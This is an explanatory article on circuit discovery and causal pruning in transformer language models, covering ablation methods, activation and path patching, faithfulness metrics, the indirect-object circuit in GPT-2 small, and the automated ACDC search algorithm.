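# Circuit discovery and causal pruning of neural networks

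## What a circuit is, and how removing a part tests what it does

Circuit discovery is the search for the few parts of a trained neural network that produce a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Causal pruning means removing or replacing parts based on their effect on a behaviour. Researchers use it to check an explanation of that behaviour, and sometimes to remove an unwanted one. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Most of the work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

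### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model keeps a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts as this vector.

Each layer then adds to the sum in two stages. The first is attention, in which several attention heads run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies information from those positions to the current one. The second stage is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Its hidden units, the MLP neurons, each compute a single number, called an activation.

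Heads and MLPs both read from the stream through a linear map and add their output back to it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step for layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the summed output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP. After the last layer, one more linear map turns the stream into logits.

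Because each component only adds its output to a shared sum, whatever a head writes in layer 2 is still available in layer 9, unless a component in between adds its negative. Researchers therefore draw the model as a computation graph whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one component to any later one that can read its output, so edges can skip many layers.

The size of the graph depends on what counts as a node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) represented five models, each with two to four billion parameters, as graphs in two ways. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the nodes were single MLP neurons.

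*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a small subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of responsibility in its definition, under which a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. What counts as a circuit then depends on how one draws the graph and measures performance, and more than one subgraph may qualify.

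Neurons are an obvious choice of node, but a neuron may not correspond to any one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. For example, three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, can each stand for a concept. When only the first is active, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a unit that cuts off negative values turns into 0. Two dimensions can therefore hold three concepts, as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When two are active at once, each reads as only 0.5. Elhage and colleagues saw a need for this kind of sharing in the residual stream, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If concepts overlap like this, switching off one neuron may damage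 several unrelated ones.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so only a few are active on any input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept and can serve as a node. A transcoder is similar, but it uses sparse features to imitate an MLP layer's input-to-output computation. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves an error term nobody can interpret. They also note that some features split a concept into pieces or absorb part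 of another. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them in June as a valuable tool.

### Switching a part off

Ablating a component means running the model with that component's activation forced to a different value. Everything downstream then computes as usual from the altered stream. Ablating a node sends the altered value to every later component, while ablating a single edge sends it to only one.

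The result of an ablation depends a good deal on what value replaces the component's activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation from a run on another input.

Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, and only the variation within that range matters for the task. During training, later layers have adjusted to a constant of about 5. Zero ablation removes this constant along with the variation, so it changes the activation by at least 24 times the neuron's largest deviation from its mean. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5 and removes only the variation. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice, so they used mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*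 (2024) supports this choice, since in its experiments more components had to stay in the circuit to maintain performance under zero ablation.

Mean and resample ablation, however, leave in place whatever is constant across the reference inputs, which may be part of what one wants to explain. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true circuit was known. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only one thing the program uses, the position of each token. Position does not vary between inputs, so resample ablation of that edge changes nothing and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the edge is included.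 Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one while searching with resample ablation, and their three search algorithms appeared to fall short. Once Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both the search and the reference circuit, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

The effect is just as visible in trained models. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, recovered 87% of the model's performance in the test its discoverers used. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they replaced nodes or edges. Other combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

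Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain much of this sensitivity by separating two effects of an ablation. The intended effect is deletion, in which the model loses the component's information about the input. The other effect, which they call spoofing, occurs because the replacement value carries information of its own. That information may lead later components to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed and produce states that never occurred in training.

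They replace the activation with the constant that increases the average loss least, found by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than that of its best constant. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on a name-completion task, the best constant caused 11% of the loss caused by zero ablation, 33% of that caused by mean ablation and 18% of that caused by resample ablation. By this accounting, most of the importance measured by the usual methods came from passing misleading values to later parts of the network.

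### Three runs: clean, corrupted, patched

Activation patching is a more targeted form of replacement. It requires a counterfactual input, which is a prompt altered just enough to change the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", with "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The procedure runs the model three times.

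1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones carry this information.

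The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the value is 4 for the clean run, −4 for the corrupted run and 2 for the patched run. The effect is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

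The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds to the residual stream and so shifts the difference by a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities are less suitable. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had helped.

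Patching can detect only components that process the difference between the two prompts. If the pair is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment will miss any component that determines that the answer is a country, since that holds for both. The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the results. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark with adding random noise to its embedding. The noise produced a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as the swap did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend the swap.

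### Necessary or sufficient

The three runs above copy clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two methods can give quite different lists of components.

Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer, because the model still lacks the word "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores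 it completely, because the activation copied from the clean run already includes what the head and the two words contributed. A late component can therefore look sufficient by itself even when earlier components did most of the computation.

An experimenter with a candidate circuit can intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it, in either direction. Miller and colleagues describe the four resulting tests.

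| Prompt | Activations copied in | Where | If the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted | The circuit | Performance collapses |
| Corrupted | Clean | The circuit | Performance returns |
| Clean | Corrupted | Everything else | Performance persists |
| Corrupted | Clean | Everything else | Performance stays low |

The tests in rows two and three both compare the circuit with the full model, but row three is stricter when the experimenter ablates edges, because information about the clean prompt can reach the output only along the circuit's own edges. In row two, the restored signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

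### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores put numbers on the third and first rows of the table, usually with mean ablation as the intervention. Write m for the chosen measure, such as the average logit difference. Then m(M) is the score of the full model, m(C) the score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, m(M∖C) the score when the circuit itself is ablated and the rest kept, and m(∅) the score when everything is ablated. In the form that Arora and colleagues use,

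Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The second name is confusing, since a lower number means a more complete circuit.

For example, a model might have a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when every node is ablated. A candidate circuit scores 3.3 on its own, and the model without the circuit scores 1.2. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.20. We subtract m(∅), here 0.5, because a model with every node ablated may still lean towards one of the two answers, and that lean should not count towards the circuit's score.

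Neither score has to lie between 0 and 1. Some components make the correct answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. The scores also depend on whether averaging or division comes first. Arora and colleagues average over prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt before averaging gave substantially higher percentages for the same GPT-2 circuit.

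Wang and colleagues had proposed a stricter standard of completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K and the whole model without K should have similar scores. If K is the entire circuit, this compares m(∅) with m(M∖C), the only one of these comparisons in the normalised formula. A circuit of n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice researchers can only test a sample of them.

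Removing any sizeable set of components harms a model, so a large drop in accuracy after ablating a circuit does not by itself show that the task depends on that circuit in particular. Li and Subramani therefore subtracted the drop caused by ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Most of their circuits caused a larger drop than the random set. They then compared ablating a task's own circuit with ablating the circuits of other tasks, and the circuits made of heads and MLP blocks did poorly on this test. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under one discovery method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. Such a circuit may be necessary for a task only because the model needs it for nearly every task.

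### Redundancy

Removing one part at a time fails when two parts do the same job. Let a model's output be

output = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

The full model outputs min(1, 2) = 1. Removing either a or b alone leaves the output at min(1, 1) = 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. An experimenter who ablates one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, though together they are the whole mechanism.

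Denoising works better here. In a corrupted run where a = b = 0 and the output is 0, restoring either part brings the output back to 1, so denoising identifies both. Measuring completeness also reveals the problem. The circuit containing only a has a perfect faithfulness of 1 because a is sufficient, but its completeness is also 1, the worst value in this example, because b still produces the output when a is removed. Only the circuit containing both parts has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

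Wang and colleagues introduced their completeness test with the same structure, two parallel circuits joined by an OR. The example was relevant to their work because they had found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the main heads are ablated. Real backups usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30%. In such cases, the measured effect of ablating a component is smaller than its normal contribution.

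### From saving computation to testing causes

Deleting parts of a network is older than the attempt to explain one. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted smaller networks that would run faster and generalise better. They defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error that deleting it would cause. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error would have taken far too long, so they estimated the change from the curvature of the error. For small changes δu in the weights,

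δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (the last sum over i ≠ j)

where the g terms are first derivatives and the h terms second derivatives. At the end of training the error is at a minimum, so the first sum vanishes. They also dropped the last sum, which describes how weights interact. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, and its saliency is therefore hₖₖuₖ² / 2.

Le Cun and colleagues trained the network, computed the saliencies, set the weights with the lowest saliencies to zero, retrained, and repeated. On a network of 2,578 parameters that recognised handwritten digits, the predicted error matched the actual error for about the first 800 deletions. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or roughly 60%, with almost no loss of performance.

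Beyond 800 deletions the prediction failed, partly because it left out interactions. In the redundancy example, which is the extreme case, the output is flat around a = b = 1, so every derivative is zero and each part gets a saliency of zero. The estimated change from deleting both is 0 + 0 = 0, but the true change is 1. Hassibi and Stork (1992) restored the interaction terms in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*. Of the methods they compared, only theirs always deleted the correct weights from a small network trained on XOR, a function that depends on its two inputs jointly.

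Causal pruning also removes parts of a network, but its purpose is to learn what they do. Researchers measure the effect on a particular behaviour instead of the overall training error, and look for the parts whose removal does the most damage. Retraining was essential for compression, but here it would spoil the test, because the network could learn a new route around the missing part. Researchers still need estimates that take little computation, and later methods score components from gradients or learn a mask of on/off switches.

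Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, joins the two traditions by replacing a mechanism with a simpler one instead of deleting it. The replacement is either a constant or a linear function of the remaining units plus a constant. The next layer can absorb either one exactly. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives 3a₁ + 2a₂ + 1. If a₂ becomes the constant 0.5, the input becomes 3a₁ + 2. If a₂ becomes 2a₁ + 0.1, the input becomes 7a₁ + 1.2. Either way, the result is a smaller, ordinary network without a₂. One can then test the reduction as an account of the computation by copying activations between runs in both the original and the reduced network and checking whether the two networks still give the same answer.

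Asiaee also proposes a check on any method for choosing units. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, so it shouldn't change which units are chosen. An existing method that keeps the units with the highest variance fails this check. When Asiaee rescaled units at random in a small image classifier and kept half of them, the sets chosen before and after had an overlap of 0.35, where 1 means identical sets and chance gives about 0.33. When units were chosen by their variance times the squared size of their outgoing weights, which cancels the rescaling, the overlap was exactly 1.

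The practical gains are smaller. When three quarters of the units were kept, the reduced classifier agreed with the original on 85.8% of the activation-copying tests, compared with 85.0% for the variance method, a difference within the noise. Asiaee also pruned the last MLP of a small image transformer and then fine-tuned it. All six selection methods, including random choice, finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.6% accuracy, and the highest accuracy came from keeping a random quarter of the units. Accuracy after fine-tuning is evidently a very poor guide to which units mattered in the original network.

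## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: a circuit found by hand

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues traced one grammatical decision through these 144 heads, largely by hand. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. A simple way to get the right answer is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

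### The task and its counterfactual

They generated prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. In some prompts the indirect object (A) comes before the subject (B), so the names follow the order ABBA, counting the answer as the last name, as in the example above. In others the subject comes first, and the order is BABA.

Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name (the indirect object) exceeded that of the other name (the subject) by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. Its average probability was only 49%, since words such as "the" can also follow.

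The counterfactual prompts have three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so the prompt doesn't favor one answer. Wang and colleagues used averages over these prompts for mean ablation, which removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammatical information that a name should come next. Averages over the original prompts would have kept the information that some name is repeated, because every original prompt repeats one.

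### Path patching

Activation patching changes what a head sends to every later component. It therefore can't distinguish a head that writes the answer itself from one that works through later heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the activations.
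2. Run it on the original prompt and store those too.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sending head set to its counterfactual activation and all other heads frozen at their original ones. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, set the receiver to the recorded value, let everything after it compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

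The frozen heads block any route that passes through another head. The third run recomputes the MLPs, so a route through them counts as direct.

The receiver can be the final residual stream or a head's query, key or value, the three vectors the head computes at each position. The match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one determines how much the head attends to the earlier position. The value is the information the head copies from there.

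Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the final residual stream at the last token as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference a good deal, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and found four in layers 7 and 8. The values of those four depended mainly on two heads in layers 0 and 3 and two in layers 5 and 6. The keys of the heads in layers 5 and 6 depended on heads in layers 2 and 4. Patching the keys of the four heads in layers 7 and 8 revealed three more heads with more diffuse attention.

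### One prompt through the circuit

The table lists the seven classes of head in the order they act on the example prompt. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject".

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Reads from | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | A record that "John" came just before |
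| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | The position of the first "John", and a sign that the name has recurred |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal that turns later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
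| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Names, in varying proportions | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

Induction heads were already known to raise the logit of B when a text contains A B and later A again. They do this by attending to the token that followed the first A. Here the same mechanism makes them attend to "went", but later heads use their output to locate the first "John".

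The S-inhibition heads connect the detection of the repeated name to the choice of answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads write both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, they patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. In some, the first two names had swapped places. In others, the names were unrelated to the originals, or the subject and indirect object had exchanged roles. The resulting logit differences roughly followed

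logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position information and −1 for the reversed version, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. Reversing both gave a measured difference of −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing the position alone gave −0.99, which was already enough to change the answer.

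The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Replacing them with outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

The name movers then copy whichever name they attend to, and on average they place 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To test this copying in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this hedging limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

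The circuit has 26 heads, each active only at certain positions, and makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the circuit relies on MLPs whose contribution it does not explain.

### Three scores

With the other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so its faithfulness was 87% (3.10 / 3.56). A circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the three diffuse heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, which makes it the better circuit by faithfulness alone. Removing the two negative name movers from the 26-head circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07. In the smaller circuit, this gain offsets much of the loss from leaving out other heads.

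To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the two. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model, but the 13-head circuit did not. They also searched greedily for the most damaging sets, which produced gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit, or 87% of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly. One such set consisted of heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three classes, and the researchers could not explain why this kind of mixture was so damaging.

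Their third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter. A head passes if removing it makes a clear difference after some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference, but the effects varied widely. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scored 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised the score to 1.01. With the other name movers and the negative heads removed, restoring backup head 9.0 raised the score only from 0.41 to 0.45.

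### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though the name movers write the answer. When they repeated the path patching, they found that other heads had taken over. They labelled the eight strongest that did not already belong to a class as backup name movers, and acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the subject. The negative name movers also opposed "Mary" less after the ablation, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it.

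Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could train the remaining parts to compensate. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be a necessary cause, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

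They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the top answer and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

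Ranking components by ablation would therefore undervalue those that have backups. Backups also make it unclear which heads belong in the circuit. In a normal run, the name movers write "Mary" and the backup heads do little, so a description of that run could leave the backups out. But that description would wrongly predict what happens when the name movers are ablated.

### Testing the account

If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then rated the subject as more likely than the indirect object on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject, John, instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the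 model relies on duplicate detection, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

The numerical score is less robust. The 87% came from ablating nodes, but the circuit is defined by its edges. Miller and colleagues consider edge ablation at the specified positions the best match for the hypothesis, and that method gave a median score well over 100%. The circuit also scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Even within a single test, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes are possible because the score is divided by the full model's logit difference, which may be close to zero on some prompts. An average of 87% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

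In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst of these errors. Using resample ablation, they compared the circuit's outputs with the full model's on a million pairs of prompts. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. When both prompts in a pair had the same place and object, the average divergence was 0.59, but the highest was 8.83. In one of the worst cases, the prompt describes Alicia and Steven having fun at a hospital and ends "Steven gave a kiss to". The full model's top answer was "Alicia" and the circuit's was "Steven".

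In the ten cases where the circuit matched the model worst, the circuit's top answer was always the subject. All ten came from the same template, and eight involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the other two cases involved a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects, so the pattern is tentative.

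When the replacement activations came from prompts with any place and object, the average divergence rose to 5.15, and the circuit often answered "them" where the full model gave the right name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test by pointing out that places and objects play no part in the original explanation, so changing them should not matter. But KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and the circuit was only meant to explain the choice between two names. The matched failures are more damaging because in those the circuit chooses the wrong name.

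### One circuit for each prompt

All these tests apply one circuit to every prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++, which needs neither patching nor counterfactual prompts. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and asks why each head attended where it did. A head's attention score between positions d and s, before normalisation, is a sum over pairs of directions:

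score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and the head's weights determine the directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ. Each residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the method can divide the score into contributions, each from one component along one direction. It ranks these by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become the edges of the circuit. The method then repeats this for each earlier head it has reached.

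For GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into two families, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, and the wording of the template made little difference. Name mover 9.9 appears in both families but receives very different signals. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, where Jack gives the basketball, four heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attends to the marked name. In ABBA prompts the indirect object comes first, so this cue would pick out the wrong name, and 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. A single circuit averages over these two routes, which may partly explain why it scored differently on the two name orders.

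A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a statistical check for fitting better than chance. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. The families do not depend on the descriptions, because Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by shared edges and directions. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by wording instead of name order, so the division by name order is not a general property of the task.

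### What survives of "the" circuit

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that researchers often speak of "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification) as a single object. The list of 26 heads is hard to defend as that object, because which heads it includes depends on an arbitrary cut-off for backup heads, and its score depends on the type of ablation. It is also not the only possible subgraph. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two that each chose the right name every time but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges.

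The explanation of how the model chooses a name is better supported than the list of heads in the circuit. Its best evidence comes from changing a few heads' outputs, or the prompt itself, while leaving the rest of the model intact, so it does not depend on exactly which heads belong to the circuit. Reversing the position information in four heads makes GPT-2 small answer "John", and repeating "Mary" makes it err far more often. So on prompts like these, the S-inhibition heads carry information about which name occurs twice to the last token, and this information largely determines which name later heads copy. The exact cues vary with the order of the names, and other heads can do the copying if the usual name movers are missing.

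## Comparing years in GPT-2 small: automating the search

Wang and colleagues had to choose each round of patching by hand, and finding a circuit for any other behaviour would take the same work. Since 2023 researchers have automated much of this search. Several groups tested their algorithms on a second behaviour of GPT-2 small, comparing two years, because it already had a circuit found by hand that they could check their results against.

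### The circuit found by hand

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built prompts of this kind from 120 nouns and seven centuries. They scored the model by

probability difference = P(end year > YY) − P(end year ≤ YY)

where YY stands for the last two digits of the start year. The score can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts.

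In the counterfactual prompts, the start year always ends in 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Nearly every end year is valid after 1701, so a component given this version no longer receives information that favours 33 over 31.

Path patching showed that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 make the largest direct contributions to the answer. An MLP works on one position at a time, so the MLPs at the last token depend on attention heads for the start year. Working backwards, Hanna and colleagues found seven such heads in layers 5 to 9, including 9.1. These heads attend to YY and copy it to the last position. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of all later years, while MLP 11 raises mainly those of the next 50 or so. MLP 8 acts mostly through the other three. Patching its direct contribution to the output lowered performance by 14%, and patching its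 contribution through later MLPs lowered it by 39%.

MLP 10 makes the comparison by summing the effects of several neurons. Each neuron makes some end years more likely and others less likely in a fixed pattern, and its activation only scales that pattern. The correct pattern changes with the start year, so no single neuron can produce it. The ten most important neurons together already produce a rough version.

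To test the circuit, the researchers fed the original prompt only along the circuit's paths and gave the rest of the model the 01 version. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −0.366, meaning the model gave invalid years more total probability than valid ones.

The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a similar sentence about a price range. It recovered only 67.8% on an ascending list of years, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. The circuit is also active on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be below 32, but the model predicts later years. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model uses other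 components and repeats 32. GPT-2 small therefore has a mechanism for certain kinds of sentence rather than a general ability to compare numbers.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the work of earlier researchers into three steps. A researcher chooses a behaviour with a dataset and a measure, decides what counts as a node, and then patches until only the necessary edges remain. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step:

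```
H = the full graph
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge w → v:
        H_new = H without this edge
        if KL(model, H_new) − KL(model, H) < τ:
            H = H_new
return H
```

When an edge is removed, v receives w's activation from the counterfactual prompt instead of the original one. KL(model, H) is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the reduced graph H, averaged over the prompts. If removing the edge raises this divergence by less than the threshold τ, the edge stays removed.

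The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, a hundred removals that each add 0.005 would all pass and together raise the divergence by 0.5.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the hand-made circuit, and they cover all five of its component types. But they make up only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of that circuit. It is hard to say how many of the others ACDC should have found, because the researchers filled in parts of the reconstruction by connecting whole groups of components, which probably added edges that the task doesn't need.

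The 68-edge run used the probability difference instead of KL divergence, with τ = 0.01585, and was a favourable case for that measure. Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and plotted the share of reference edges that ACDC found against the share of other edges it wrongly kept. The area under this curve, which would be 1 for perfect recovery, was 0.853 for greater-than with KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference.

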